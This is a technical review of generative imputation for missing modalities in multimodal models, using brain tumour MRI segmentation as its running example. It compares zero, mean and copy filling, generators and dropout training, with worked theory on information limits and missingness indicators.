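# Generative imputation of missing modalities in multimodal models: gains over zero or mean filling and the risk of hallucinated inputs

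## What a missing modality is and the ways to fill it

A multimodal model is a machine-learning model that takes several kinds of input together, such as video with its soundtrack and transcript, or a chest X-ray with a table of blood results. Each kind or channel of input is a modality. Developers usually train these models on cases where every modality is present, but in use one is often missing, and the model still needs something in its place. The simplest substitute is a block of zeros or an average. Generative imputation, which takes more computation, uses a second model to produce a plausible version of the missing modality from the available ones.

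Brain tumour segmentation is a useful running example. A segmenter labels each voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) of a scan as healthy tissue or as some part of a tumour. Most tumour segmenters are built to take four MRI sequences, which are scans of the same head with different scanner settings. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* (Brak, Kaymakcioglu and colleagues, 2026) lists what each one shows. T1 shows anatomy, bleeding and calcification. Contrast-enhanced T1, taken after a gadolinium injection, highlights the active part of the tumour. T2 is sensitive to water, so swelling around the tumour looks bright. FLAIR suppresses the signal from the fluid around the brain and in its ventricles, which makes lesions next to that fluid easier to see.

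The contrast scan differs from the rest because it depends on gadolinium, which is not otherwise in the body. *Advanced Imaging Techniques for Newly Diagnosed and Recurrent Gliomas* explains that high-grade tumours damage the barrier between blood and brain, so gadolinium leaks through and appears bright on T1. In the data described in *The Brain Tumor Segmentation (BraTS) Challenge 2023* (Li, Conte and colleagues, 2023), annotators use contrast T1 to define both the enhancing tumour and its dead core, and FLAIR to define the swollen and infiltrated tissue around them. Losing one sequence can therefore mean losing the evidence that defines a region.

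An encoder turns raw input into features, which are arrays of numbers that summarise it, and a fusion step combines the features of the different modalities. Some segmenters stack all four sequences like the colour channels of a photograph and pass them through a single encoder. Others give each sequence its own encoder and then combine the resulting features, for example by taking their mean and standard deviation. *A review of deep learning for brain tumor analysis in MRI* describes this second design, which accepts any number of sequences. Imputation can produce a fake scan before the encoder or fake features after it. In both cases, the downstream model is the predictor that receives the filled-in input.

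### Why inputs go missing

Incomplete MRI scans are common. *Robust Deep Learning–based Segmentation of Glioblastoma on Routine Clinical MRI Scans* (Eijgelaar, Visser and colleagues, 2020) reports on 634 patients from six hospitals, 54% of whom lacked at least one sequence other than contrast T1, which the study required. *Multi-class glioma segmentation on real-world data with missing MRI sequences* covers 480 hospital cases from the same project, of which 204 lacked plain T1, 186 lacked T2 and only 19 lacked FLAIR. These numbers slightly understate how often hospital scans are incomplete, since the study admitted only patients with contrast T1 and at least one of T2 and FLAIR.

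MRI sequences can be missing because patients move, time runs out, or extra sequences cost too much. Severe kidney disease and hypersensitivity to gadolinium can also prevent the use of contrast, as *Uncertainty-aware feature mapping and adaptive inference for brain tumor segmentation* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes. The allergy is rare, at 0.079% in one series that *Gadolinium* cites, but it recurred in 30% of patients who had reacted before. Outside radiology, ECG leads detach, devices lose contact, and privacy rules keep some records out of datasets. *Deep Multimodal Learning with Missing Modality* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a case on Mars, where the Ingenuity helicopter's inclinometer failed because of repeated cold and heat, and NASA had to patch how its navigation software started up.

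A missing modality is wholly absent for a case, so all the evidence about it has to come from other channels. When a sensor only drops out temporarily, the signal before and after the gap also constrains the lost part. In *MuteBench*, Zheng, Kan and colleagues (2026) tested six model designs on nine physiological datasets under both conditions. Losing whole channels lowered classification performance more than temporary gaps did on seven of the nine datasets.

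It also matters whether a modality is missing during training, in use, or both. Liu and colleagues assume that all four sequences are available during training and that only contrast T1 is missing in use. This is easier for a generator, which needs examples with the modality present to learn what to produce. Zheng and colleagues instead remove inputs at the same rate in training and testing. Hospital archives are usually incomplete at both stages, though not always in the same way. They also make a generator harder to evaluate, because where a scan was never made, there is no real scan to compare with the generated one. Researchers mostly get round this by taking complete cases and deleting part of the data.

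### When the absence itself carries information

Deleting data at random relies on a strong assumption about why data go missing. Statisticians classify the reasons using a taxonomy that dates to Donald Rubin in 1976, which Fan (2026) states in formulas in *An Interdisciplinary and Cross-Task Review on Missing Data Imputation*. Here, O denotes the observed values, U the unobserved values, and M the pattern of which values are observed and which are not.

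- Data are missing completely at random if P(M | O, U) = P(M). A disk fails and takes a week of FLAIR scans with it.
- They are missing at random if P(M | O, U) = P(M | O). A department skips contrast for patients with poor kidney function, and kidney function is among the recorded inputs.
- They are missing not at random if M still depends on U after one has accounted for O. In Fan's example, heavier people are more inclined to decline a survey about weight.

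The name of the middle category, "missing at random," can mislead at first, because data in this category can be missing systematically as long as the observed data account for the absence.

A doctor who sees a patient without fever might not order a test for C-reactive protein (CRP), a blood marker of inflammation. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, on the reuse of routine laboratory data, lists the missing CRP value as most likely normal. It also lists an opposite case, in which shingles is so obvious that nobody orders the antibody test and the missing value is most likely abnormal. The CRP value is missing at random if the doctor went by temperature alone and the record contains the temperature, but it is probably missing not at random if the doctor went by how the patient looked. The database entry is blank either way, and according to *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence*, observational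 data alone cannot distinguish the causes.

Whether a test was ordered can itself help predict a patient's outcome. *Prediction of postoperative infections by strategic data imputation and explainable machine learning* found that the odds of a CRP test on day seven were six times higher for surgical patients who developed an infection. *Preserving Informative Presence* tested a hospital early-warning model that used only vital signs and age. Adding a yes-or-no input for whether anyone had ordered laboratory tests, without the results, raised the model's AUROC (a ranking score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) from 0.831 to 0.849. For a related model in the same study, filling missing results with normal values worked better than filling them with averages or using a standard statistical imputation procedure.

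A generator learns from patients who had the test, and they were generally sicker than those who didn't. If nothing in the observed inputs explains why a healthy-looking patient went untested, the generator will give that patient a value that is too high. *From Classical Machine Learning to Emerging Foundation Models* (2025) criticizes generative methods for often assuming, without saying so, that data are missing at random. Evaluations often make the stronger assumption that data are missing completely at random. Li and colleagues delete one of the four sequences at random from each test case, and *Prediction Pipeline Selection for Incomplete Clinical Data via Missingness Fingerprints* cites a review of 46 imputation studies on health records in which missing completely at random was the most common simulation, at 63%. Gains measured this way are more likely to hold for data lost by accident,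 as in a disk failure, than for tests that were skipped because nobody thought them necessary.

### Zeros, averages and copies

What zero filling means depends on how the data are scaled. In a raw MRI file, zero is black, like the air around the head. Many pipelines first rescale each scan so that its average intensity is zero, and a block of zeros then represents a uniform mid-grey. Eijgelaar and colleagues note that their network received this kind of input, so their zero filling was a form of mean filling. Another form of mean filling uses the average of each variable, or each voxel position, over the training data. Fan objects that mean filling understates the variance, since every patient with a missing value gets the same replacement. Zeros have one advantage in a neural network, which is that the missing input adds nothing to the sums in the first layer, because a weight times zero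 is zero. However, the later layers were trained on sums that included that input.

Copy filling puts another observed channel in the empty slot, for instance T2 where FLAIR should be. Moshe, Buchsweiler and colleagues (2024), in *Handling Missing MRI Data in Brain Tumors Classification Tasks*, compared it with black images and generated scans, using a classifier that separates low-grade from high-grade gliomas. On a public test set of 335 patients, the classifier's accuracy was 0.82 with real inputs, 0.82 with generated scans, 0.79 with copies and 0.68 with black images. Because 259 of the patients had high-grade tumours, always predicting "high-grade" would have given an accuracy of 0.77, slightly below the result with copies and well above the result with black images.

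Another option is to copy the missing modality from another patient. Wu and colleagues consider this unsuitable for segmentation, which makes sense because the donor's tumour is in a different place. Some versions choose a donor with the same diagnosis. This works when preparing training data, but not when the model is in use, because the diagnosis is then what it has to predict.

The damage a crude filling does depends heavily on whether the downstream model was trained on inputs filled that way. A frozen model was trained only on complete inputs and is left unchanged, while a retrained model has learned from filled-in inputs. Training shapes a network's output for inputs like those in its training set. A frozen model's training set contains nothing like a blank FLAIR beside three normal scans, so training has not constrained its output for that input.

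Eijgelaar and colleagues took a segmenter trained on complete public scans and blanked out sequences for 20 patients from one hospital. The scores below are median Dice, which runs from 0 for no overlap with the expert's outline to 1 for a perfect match.

| Sequences blanked out | Median Dice |
|---|---|
| None | 0.53 |
| T1 | 0.66 |
| T2 | 0.30 |
| FLAIR | 0.13 |
| FLAIR and T1 | 0.41 |

Removing T1 as well as FLAIR raised the score from 0.13 to 0.41. A segmenter that made good use of its inputs could not gain from losing one, so much of the drop to 0.13 must come from the unfamiliar combination of inputs rather than the lost information. Twenty patients is a small sample, but the same trend appeared at the other hospitals.

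*A Self-Adaptive Network For Multiple Sclerosis Lesion Segmentation From Multi-Contrast MRI* (2018) similarly reports that a four-sequence network's Dice fell to 0 when zeros replaced FLAIR. The same architecture reached 0.692 when trained from the start on only the other three sequences. The validation data were four scans of one person, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but a gap this large is hard to dismiss.

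Contrast T1 is a less clear case. *CoNeS* (2023) reports a Dice of 0.068 for enhancing tumour when zeros replace this sequence, and attributes the low score to enhancement being visible only there. That very likely explains most of the loss, but testing a frozen model with a blank input cannot show how much of the loss comes from missing information. Measuring that requires a segmenter trained without contrast T1. Sperrin and colleagues, as summarised in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026), argue that developers should train on the same kind of missingness that the model will meet in use. Modality dropout does this by removing inputs at random during training, and a missingness indicator adds an input that marks which modalities are absent.

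### Generators and the scores they receive

Generators come in a handful of kinds.

- An autoencoder compresses the observed inputs into a short code and decodes the missing one from it; the variational version uses a distribution over codes, from which one can draw repeatedly.
- A translation network maps one image straight to another, for example T2 to FLAIR.
- A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator against a second network that classifies its output as real or fake.
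- A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step, with the observed inputs as a guide.
- A flow-matching model learns a velocity field that carries noise to data along a continuous path.
- A large pretrained model can supply some modalities without any training on the task, as when it writes a caption to stand in for missing text.

A completion is one generated version of the missing modality. Generative models that start from random noise can produce many different completions for the same patient.

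Two families of scores apply, and they measure different things. Task metrics measure how well the downstream model performs. The Dice score for a predicted region A and a reference region B is 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|), so two regions of 100 voxels each that share 80 score 0.8. Brain tumour studies usually report it separately for the enhancing tumour, the tumour core and the whole tumour. Two experts who outline the same whole tumour typically overlap by 74% to 85%, according to Brak and colleagues, so a perfect score is not a realistic target. Classifiers are usually scored by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

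Fidelity metrics grade the generated data themselves. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is 10 log₁₀(R² / MSE), in decibels, where R is the range of possible intensities and MSE the mean squared error over all pixels. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches. If the real and generated patches have means a and b, variances s² and t², and covariance c, then

SSIM = (2ab + k₁)(2c + k₂) / ((a² + b² + k₁)(s² + t² + k₂)),

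where k₁ and k₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero; the score for an image is the average over its patches, and 1 means identical. Fréchet inception distance (FID) does not compare image with image at all. It passes a set of real images and a set of generated ones through a pretrained network, fits a normal distribution to the features of each set, and computes

FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

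from the two means m and covariance matrices C. Lower is better. A generator could give every patient somebody else's scan and still have an excellent FID.

PSNR can also be high when a generated scan omits a small feature. Suppose a generated contrast scan is perfect except that it omits a bright tumour rim, which fills 0.5% of the image and should be brighter by 30% of the intensity range, R. The mean squared error is 0.005 × 0.3² = 0.00045 of R², and the PSNR is 33.5 decibels. Moshe and colleagues report an average of 32.94 for their generated scans on the public dataset and describe the similarity as high. Their scans may well be good, but a missing rim could not have been detected from this number. Li and colleagues' challenge partly addresses this problem by computing SSIM separately inside the tumour and in healthy brain, and by running a segmenter on the completed set.

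The omitted rim is an example of hallucinated content, meaning a realistic feature in a generated input that is false for the case at hand, or the false absence of a real one. Older papers use "hallucination" neutrally, as the name of a method. In *Learning With Side Information Through Modality Hallucination*, Hoffman, Gupta and Darrell (2016) trained a network to take an ordinary colour image and mimic the features that a second network extracts from a depth image, which improved object detection. *Learning with privileged information via adversarial discriminative modality distillation* (2018) uses the term for a similar network and stresses that the aim is useful depth features, not an accurate depth map.

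## Deciding whether a generated input can help

A generator computes the missing input from the available ones, so a synthetic FLAIR scan, however realistic, adds no information about the patient beyond what the other three sequences contain. Classifiers still score much better with generated scans than with black images. Understanding how both can be true makes it easier to predict when a generator will be worth building.

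### The information limit

As before, O is the observed input and U the missing one. Let Y be the label. A trained generator is a fixed function g, which takes O and some random noise W and returns a completion G = g(O, W). The noise comes from a random number generator, so it is independent of the patient's scans and of the diagnosis. For a given O, the only thing that can still vary in G is W, and therefore

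P(Y | O, G) = P(Y | O).

The Bayes-optimal predictor is the best possible predictor from a given set of inputs, with unlimited data. To maximize accuracy, it picks the most probable label given those inputs. The equation above implies that it picks the same label with or without the completion.

The same ceiling holds for every other predictor h that takes both O and G, however good the generator is. For any fixed noise value w, h(O, g(O, w)) is a function of O alone, so its accuracy cannot exceed that of the Bayes-optimal predictor on O. The overall accuracy of h is the average of these accuracies over w, so it cannot exceed the ceiling either.

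A general version of this is the data processing inequality: processing a signal cannot increase its mutual information with the label. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, prove the corresponding result for classification error with two classes.

Two cases can look like exceptions. The first is a system that also looks up the patient's older scans. Its completion may well carry new information, but the older scans are observed inputs and belong in O. The second is when the absence itself is informative. *Prediction with Missing Data* (Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts severe brain injury from the use of anticoagulants. A badly injured patient may be unable to report their medication, so a blank entry is evidence of severe injury. The paper distinguishes P(Y | O), which ignores the missingness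 pattern M, from P(Y | O, M), which includes it. When absence is informative, the best achievable performance is higher with M, but a completion cannot raise that limit either.

The real modality would have added the difference in performance between the Bayes-optimal predictor on O and U together and the one on O alone. Developers can estimate this difference by training one model on both inputs and another on O alone, then comparing them on complete cases. But the estimate may not hold for patients who lack the modality. *ICYM2I* (2025) criticises discarding incomplete samples during curation and proposes a correction for estimating how much a partially observed modality adds.

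### Three clusters, worked by hand

*Characterizing the Predictive Impact of Modalities with Supervised Latent-Variable Modeling* (Madaan, Chopra and Cho, 2026) includes a small example that illustrates the limit. The two modalities, O and U, are single numbers. The points (O, U) come from three round clusters centred at (−1, −1), (−1, 1) and (1, −1), with a standard deviation of 0.5. The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the signs, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. We hide U and assume that the clusters are equally common. We also ignore the small overlap between clusters, since a coordinate lands on the wrong side of zero only about 2% of the time.

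If O is near 1, the point must belong to the third cluster, so the label is 1. If O is near −1, the point is equally likely to belong to either of the other two, which have opposite labels. The best possible accuracy is therefore 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3.

If a perfect generator fills in U for a frozen predictor that applies the XOR rule perfectly to complete inputs, overall accuracy is again 2/3. When O is near −1, the generator draws a U near −1 half the time and near 1 the other half. The draw is independent of the real U given O, so the predictor outputs 0 or 1 with full confidence but is right only half the time. Mean filling is equally accurate. The average of U is −1/3, so the predictor labels every case with O near −1 as 0, which is correct for half of them.

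Accuracy does not show the difference between these answers and the best one. When O is near −1, the correct probability of label 1 is 50%, but a single completion gives 0% or 100%. Over all cases, the mean squared error of the predicted probability is 1/6 for the Bayes-optimal predictor and 1/3 for the single completion.

Averaging repairs this. Draw many completions for the same case, run the predictor on each, and average the probabilities. With 100 draws, the average for a case with O near −1 will usually fall within about five percentage points of 50%. This works in general because

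P(Y | O) = E[P(Y | O, U) | O],

where the expectation runs over the values of U that are plausible given O. Josse, Prost and Varoquaux (2019), in *On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values*, prove that the procedure is optimal if the completions follow the true conditional distribution and missingness depends only on variables that are always observed. A frozen model can thus reach the ceiling without retraining, given a perfect generator.

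The averaging has to come after the prediction, because even the best single guess at a missing value can lead to a wrong prediction when the relation between input and outcome is curved. Josse and colleagues show this with one variable X, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an outcome equal to X² plus noise. When X is missing, the most accurate single guess is its mean, 1/2, and a predictor that squares its input returns 1/4. The best prediction is the mean of X², which is 1/3.

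### How gains arise below the ceiling

Real predictors are not Bayes-optimal, so a generated input can bring their performance closer to the optimum. The clearest case is a frozen model that needs a full input, such as the glioma segmenter that failed on a blank FLAIR. A plausible FLAIR scan would give it the kind of input it saw in training. Turgeman and Tirer regard this sort of gain as trivially expected. The gain is little evidence of how well a model retrained on the available sequences would perform.

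A second source of gain is unlabelled paired data. Hospitals may hold many paired scans without expert outlines, and a generator can learn from these pairs while a supervised single-modality predictor cannot. *A Theory of Multimodal Learning* (Lu, 2023) analyses a procedure that uses such data. One function learns to map the observed modality to the missing one from a large set of unlabelled pairs, and another learns to predict the label from both modalities on a smaller labelled set. At test time, the second function receives the first function's output in place of the missing modality.

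In Lu's example, the missing modality is U = θO, where θ is an unknown constant, and the label is sin(1/U). Dividing U by O in a single pair gives θ, and every label can then be computed from O. Someone who has only O and the labels must find θ by fitting sin(1/(θO)), which oscillates so fast near zero that many values of θ can fit the same sample. Lu's bound on the error improves on earlier single-modality bounds by up to a factor of order √n, where n is the number of training cases.

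The result holds only if the link between the modalities is learnable and the label is easier to learn from both modalities than from one. In the example, U is an exact function of O, so the observed input already contains all the information in U and the only difficulty is extracting it. A gadolinium scan is a much less favourable case if the leak in the blood-brain barrier leaves no trace in the other sequences. An improved bound is also not a measured gain, since a bound only limits how large the error can be.

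When the training set is small, processing the input can improve a classifier even without outside data. Turgeman and Tirer study two Gaussian classes and a classifier that assigns each case to the nearest class average. They project the data onto fewer dimensions while keeping the direction that separates the classes, and prove that this lowers their approximation of the error for any finite training set with equal class sizes. At the larger of the two class separations they simulate, with 100 training cases per class, their formula gives an error of 26% in 2,000 dimensions and 20% in 1,000. With 10,000 cases per class, the errors are 7.1% and 6.9%, and with unlimited data both are 6.7%.

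This shows that processing can help without adding information, and that the benefit disappears as data accumulate. It doesn't show that a generator provides such a benefit, because the projection removes irrelevant variation, while a completion usually gives the predictor more input values.

The generator can also draw on extra training data. In another experiment, Turgeman and Tirer added noise to small photographs and trained a denoiser on 15,000 clean images outside the classifier's training set. Denoising reduced classification error, and as the labelled set grew, the relative reduction first increased and then shrank. A denoiser trained without clean images gave similar results, so access to clean images can't fully explain the pattern.

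Filling also lets developers keep incomplete training cases that they would otherwise discard. But extra data can help even when nothing is filled in. *Better Together* (2025) describes a single model with shared weights that alternates between unpaired data from different modalities, such as images and text, which improved performance on tasks that use only one of them. A generator trained on a large outside collection therefore needs to be compared with a single-modality model that had access to the same collection. Otherwise, the effect of generating an input can't be separated from the effect of having more data.

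### Why a crude fill can be enough

A model retrained on filled-in data can learn to interpret the filled-in values. Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues (2021) prove in *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?* that, for almost every way of filling in the missing values, a sufficiently flexible learner trained on the filled-in data reaches the Bayes-optimal error as the data grow without limit.

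The theorem holds when the inputs are continuous with finite variance, and the outcome is a function of the complete inputs plus noise that averages zero given the observed values and the missingness pattern. The fill must be a smooth, deterministic function of the observed values, with one such function for each pattern. The learner must be universally consistent, meaning it approaches the best possible predictor for any distribution of data. The data can be missing for any reason, so the theorem covers data missing not at random. A similar result holds for classification into two classes.

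The proof is geometric. With three variables, filling in the third as a function of the other two places every case that lacked it on a two-dimensional surface in three-dimensional space. Cases that lacked the second variable lie on another surface. Two such surfaces typically cross along a curve that contains a negligible share of the cases, so a case's position almost always reveals which variable was missing. The learner can then use a separate rule on each surface. "Almost every" is meant topologically: the exceptions, such as two surfaces that coincide over an area, are untypical and vanish under small changes to the fill function.

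This theorem relies heavily on unlimited data, because the best rule on a sheet may differ sharply from the rule just beside it, and a learner needs many cases to find such a jump. Le Morvan and colleagues show that filling in the exact conditional mean does not remove this problem in general. They also bound the error from feeding that mean to the best complete-data predictor. The bound is small if the predictor is nearly linear in the uncertain directions or if the observed inputs closely determine the missing value. In the X² example, half the curvature times the variance is ½ × 2 × 1/12 = 1/12, the difference between 1/3 and 1/4.

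Bertsimas, Delarue and Pauphilet (2021), in *Beyond Impute-Then-Regress*, reach a sharper condition for the case of one incomplete variable. Let α be the probability that the value was missing, given that it now equals the fill and given the other inputs. If η is the probability of being missing and p the probability of being present with exactly the value used as the fill, then

α = η / (η + p).

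With unlimited data, a fixed fill gives optimal predictions for missing cases if and only if α = 1, meaning the predictor can tell which values were filled in. This is easy for a continuous measurement, because real values almost never equal the fill exactly. With categories, the fill can match many real values. Suppose smoking status is missing for 30% of patients, 50% are recorded as non-smokers, and the developer fills the gaps with "non-smoker". Then α = 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375, and the prediction for a patient with unknown status blends the two groups, giving recorded non-smokers more weight. A separate category for "unknown" avoids this.

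Bertsimas and colleagues compared these two options on 41 datasets. Filling with the most common category lowered average accuracy by 0.027 to 0.057 when they simulated the outcome. On the 35 datasets that had real outcomes, they found no significant effect. They suggest that the limited number of cases or the limited class of predictors may matter more there than the theorem.

### When a realistic fill hides the absence

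When a predictor is retrained without a missingness indicator, the condition on α requires generated inputs to be distinguishable from real data, which is the opposite of a generator's usual goal. Neither theorem directly covers random completions, but the XOR example illustrates their effect.

Suppose that U is missing completely at random in half the training cases, and a perfect generator fills each gap with one random draw. Half of the training points near (−1, 1) are real and have the label 1. The other half are completions whose true U could have been −1 or 1, so half of these have the label 1. A predictor trained on the mixture learns a probability of 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 75%. That is too high for the filled-in cases, where the true probability is 50%, and too low for the complete ones, where the label is certain, so the generator has made the predictor worse on patients who had every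 scan.

With a missingness indicator, a flexible predictor can learn to use the XOR rule when U is real and P(Y | O) when it isn't. In the second case, it doesn't need the completion. The indicator also preserves any information the absence carries about the patient. Keeping the indicator adds almost no overhead, and the reasons to keep it become stronger as generators improve.

### How much better filling helps in tables

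These theorems apply in the limit of infinite data. In *Imputation for Prediction*, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2024) measured how imputation affects prediction at ordinary sample sizes, using 19 regression datasets with numerical columns. They deleted 20% or 50% of the values completely at random and filled them in with four methods, ranging from the column mean to random forests. They then trained three kinds of predictor on the results, with and without missingness indicators. With ten repetitions and extensive tuning, the study took about a million runs.

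They scored both the filled-in values and the final predictions by R², the share of variance explained, where 1 is perfect. Each point of improvement in the filled-in values rarely raised the prediction score by more than 0.1 points. For XGBoost, a decision-tree method and the strongest predictor in the study, the increase was 0.025 points or less on average. At the 50% missing rate, the best and worst filling methods differed by about 0.3 in how well they recovered the deleted values, which translates into a gain of only 0.0075 in prediction. The weakest predictor, a plain neural network, gained the most from better filling. On a bicycle-rental dataset, each point of improvement in the filled-in values raised this network's prediction score by 0.23 points, but by about zero once the network also received the indicators.

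The indicators improved predictions even though the deletions were random and so carried no information about the outcome. Le Morvan and Varoquaux suspect that an indicator works as a switch that helps the predictor represent the jump between real and filled-in values. To test whether it mattered which values were marked, they shuffled the indicators within each case, which preserved only the number marked as missing. Performance fell for the neural networks and did not change for XGBoost.

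XGBoost did show the effect of filling in values without marking which were missing. With half the values missing, no filling method beat its built-in handling of missing values when there were no indicators, but it could benefit from the more advanced methods when indicators were added. In another experiment, larger values were more likely to be deleted, and better filling helped even less. Without indicators, more accurate filling even reduced the performance of XGBoost and one of the neural networks on average.

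The study concerns scattered gaps in tables, not whole missing modalities. A patient with a few missing columns still has the others, while a missing MRI sequence removes millions of voxels at once. The predictors were also retrained on filled-in data, which removes the advantage generation has with a frozen model, and the researchers left random completions for future work. The figure of a tenth therefore shouldn't be applied to scans. Prediction still needs to be measured directly with scans, since a large improvement in the generated data can have almost no effect on it.

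### PRIMO and the effect of a missing modality on one case

Madaan and colleagues' model, PRIMO, uses a short list of numbers z to represent the part of the missing modality that matters for the label, instead of generating a picture or a sound. A classifier then predicts the label from O and z. One network outputs a normal distribution over z, based on O alone if the other modality is missing and on both modalities if it is present.

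PRIMO trains on complete and incomplete cases together. Its variational training maximises a lower bound on the probability of the correct labels and does not reward reconstructing the missing modality. To make a prediction, PRIMO draws hundreds or thousands of values of z for each case and averages the resulting probabilities, as in the XOR calculation. Each draw is what this report calls a completion of the features.

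The researchers tested PRIMO on two datasets besides XOR. AV-MNIST pairs degraded images of handwritten digits with recordings of spoken digits that have added background noise. MIMIC-III contains hospital records from intensive care. PRIMO always received basic information from these records, such as age, admission type and chronic conditions, and the modality that could be missing was a series of 12 hourly measurements from the first day. The tasks were to predict the time of death in six categories and to predict whether a patient had a diagnosis from each of two groups, tumours and respiratory diseases. In every experiment, the second modality was missing at random with probability 0.5. The table gives accuracy in percent.

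| Task and missing modality | Single-modality model | PRIMO, modality missing | Model with both inputs | PRIMO, both inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, sound missing | 64.2 | 63.1 | 71.1 | 68.2 |
| Digits, image missing | 40.4 | 37.6 | 71.3 | 68.3 |
| Time of death, measurements missing | 76.4 | 76.2 | 77.9 | 77.1 |
| Tumour diagnosis, measurements missing | 91.4 | 91.4 | 91.4 | 91.4 |
| Respiratory diagnosis, measurements missing | 56.2 | 55.0 | 68.2 | 65.8 |

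PRIMO never beats the single-modality model when the modality is missing. The information limit makes this unsurprising, though it doesn't strictly require it, since neither model is Bayes-optimal. Madaan and colleagues call the performance comparable, which is fair for the time of death but somewhat generous for the digits, where PRIMO trails by one to three points. It also loses about three points on the digits when both inputs are present. A developer who only wants the most accurate label would do better with two separate models, one for each situation.

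What PRIMO offers in return is an estimate, for each case, of how far the missing modality could change the prediction. Let p(z) be the predicted probabilities for one draw of z, and p̄ their average over all draws. The measure is

V = E[TV(p(z), p̄)],

where TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. In the idealised XOR example, a case with O near −1 has p(z) equal to (1, 0) or (0, 1) and p̄ equal to (0.5, 0.5), so V = 0.5. A case with O near 1 gets the same prediction from every draw, so V = 0. The trained model showed the same pattern: hiding U raised V much more for negative O than for positive O. The largest possible value with K classes is 1 − 1/K, or 0.9 for ten digits.

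On AV-MNIST, V averaged 0.57 when the image was missing and 0.37 when the sound was missing. This agrees with the accuracy gains, which are 31 points from adding the image to the sound and 7 points from adding the sound to the image. In the hospital data, V was high for most respiratory predictions, as expected, since the hourly measurements include blood oxygenation. For the time of death, V was low for most patients, and the minority of high values were concentrated among patients closer to the high-risk categories. The measurements can therefore matter a great deal for some patients even though the average gain from them is 1.5 points.

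The tumour result is harder to interpret. Madaan and colleagues conclude that the basic information is sufficient, which is plausible because it includes metastatic cancer and cancers of the blood. However, the four models would also have almost identical accuracy if they all mostly predicted the more common answer. V would be low then too, because it measures how much the model's prediction changes between draws, not whether the model has learned to use the modality. A low V doesn't imply a confident prediction either. If the label is equally likely to be positive or negative even given both inputs, every draw gives 50% and V is zero.

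With those cautions, V can indicate whether the real measurement is worth obtaining for this patient, which a single completion cannot do. It could also help decide which cases to pass to a clinician. The same calculation works for any generator that can produce several completions, by running the downstream model on each and comparing the predictions. Checking the result for an individual is difficult, as Madaan and colleagues acknowledge. On complete test cases, one can hide the modality, compute V, and see how far the prediction moves when the real data are restored. But each patient has only one real scan, so this check can show only that V is right on average, not that it is right for any one patient.

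## Setting the simpler remedies a generator has to beat

A frozen model scores low with zeros in place of a missing modality mostly because the input is unfamiliar, so beating that score is weak evidence that a generator is useful. A model trained to work without the modality is much harder to beat and needs no generator.

### The FLAIR dropout study

Öchsner, Kaiser and colleagues (2026), in *A single model for glioblastoma segmentation with and without T2-FLAIR*, measured how large this effect can be. They trained nnU-Net, a widely used segmentation network, on 848 public cases and tested it on 403 patients from the University of Pennsylvania, none of whom were in the training data. They trained one version only on complete scans. For two others, they replaced the FLAIR channel with zeros in 35% or 50% of training samples. A fourth took only the other three sequences (T1, contrast T1 and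 T2). To simulate missing FLAIR scans at test time, they zeroed the channel for all 403 patients.

| Training | Median whole-tumour Dice, real FLAIR | Median whole-tumour Dice, zeros for FLAIR | Mean volume error, zeros for FLAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete scans only | 95.5% | 60.4% | −45.6 ml |
| FLAIR dropout, 35% | 95.6% | 92.6% | +0.8 ml |
| FLAIR dropout, 50% | 95.3% | 93.0% | +0.4 ml |
| Three sequences only | 93.5% | 93.5% | +0.8 ml |

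The three-sequence model has the same score in both columns because it never receives FLAIR. The volume error for 50% dropout comes from the preprint *Targeted T2-FLAIR Dropout Training Improves Robustness of nnU-Net Glioblastoma Segmentation* (2026). The preprint also reports that, with FLAIR zeroed, Dice for the swelling around the tumour was 14% for the model trained without dropout and 87% for the model trained with 35% dropout.

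Zeroing FLAIR lowered the first model's score by 35 points, but the model trained without FLAIR scored just 2 points below the first model with complete input. So about 33 of the 35 points were lost because the zeroed input was unfamiliar, and about 2 because information was missing. Even if a synthetic FLAIR scan raised the first model from 60% to 85%, retraining without FLAIR would score more than 8 points higher.

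The mean volume error can be misleading because overestimates and underestimates cancel. The range expected to contain 95% of patients' errors was also narrower with 35% dropout (−21 to +22 ml) than without dropout (−108 to +17 ml), so cancellation does not explain the improvement.

Based on these results, a generator could gain roughly two points in this cohort. It may gain more when contrast T1 is missing, because the other sequences replace contrast T1 less well than T2 replaces FLAIR. The test scans had gone through the same standardised preprocessing as the training scans, which routine hospital scans have not. Öchsner and colleagues did not test a generator, so a direct comparison has to come from other work, such as research on children's brain tumours.

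### What to compare against

A fair test needs these comparators:

- Zero, mean and copy filling with the frozen model. These are the real alternatives for a hospital that bought its segmenter and cannot retrain it.
- The same architecture retrained with modality dropout.
- A retrained model with a missingness indicator or a learned placeholder.
- A single-modality or reduced-input model, trained only on the inputs available in use.
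- The complete input, as an upper reference. It shows how much the real scan would add.

The comparison should include two results for the generator, one with the frozen model and one with a model retrained on generated inputs. Otherwise, it can mix the effect of generating inputs with the effect of retraining.

Even mean filling can reveal the diagnosis to the model if each diagnostic group has its own average. *Three-Dimensional Deep Learning with Routine Brain Magnetic Resonance Imaging and Clinical Data* trained a model to identify secondary progressive multiple sclerosis, and replaced missing T1 scans with an average of other patients' scans from the same group, such as relapsing-remitting or secondary progressive. An average over the whole training set avoids this problem.

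Reasonable remedies can have very similar scores. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* compares five of them on one transformer architecture, using 307 people with mild cognitive impairment. The models predicted who would develop Alzheimer's dementia within three years, as every combination of MRI, amyloid PET, spinal-fluid markers and genotype was removed in turn. The average AUROC was 0.881 with mean filling, 0.893 with a learned placeholder, 0.895 with dropout alone and 0.897 with mean filling plus an indicator.

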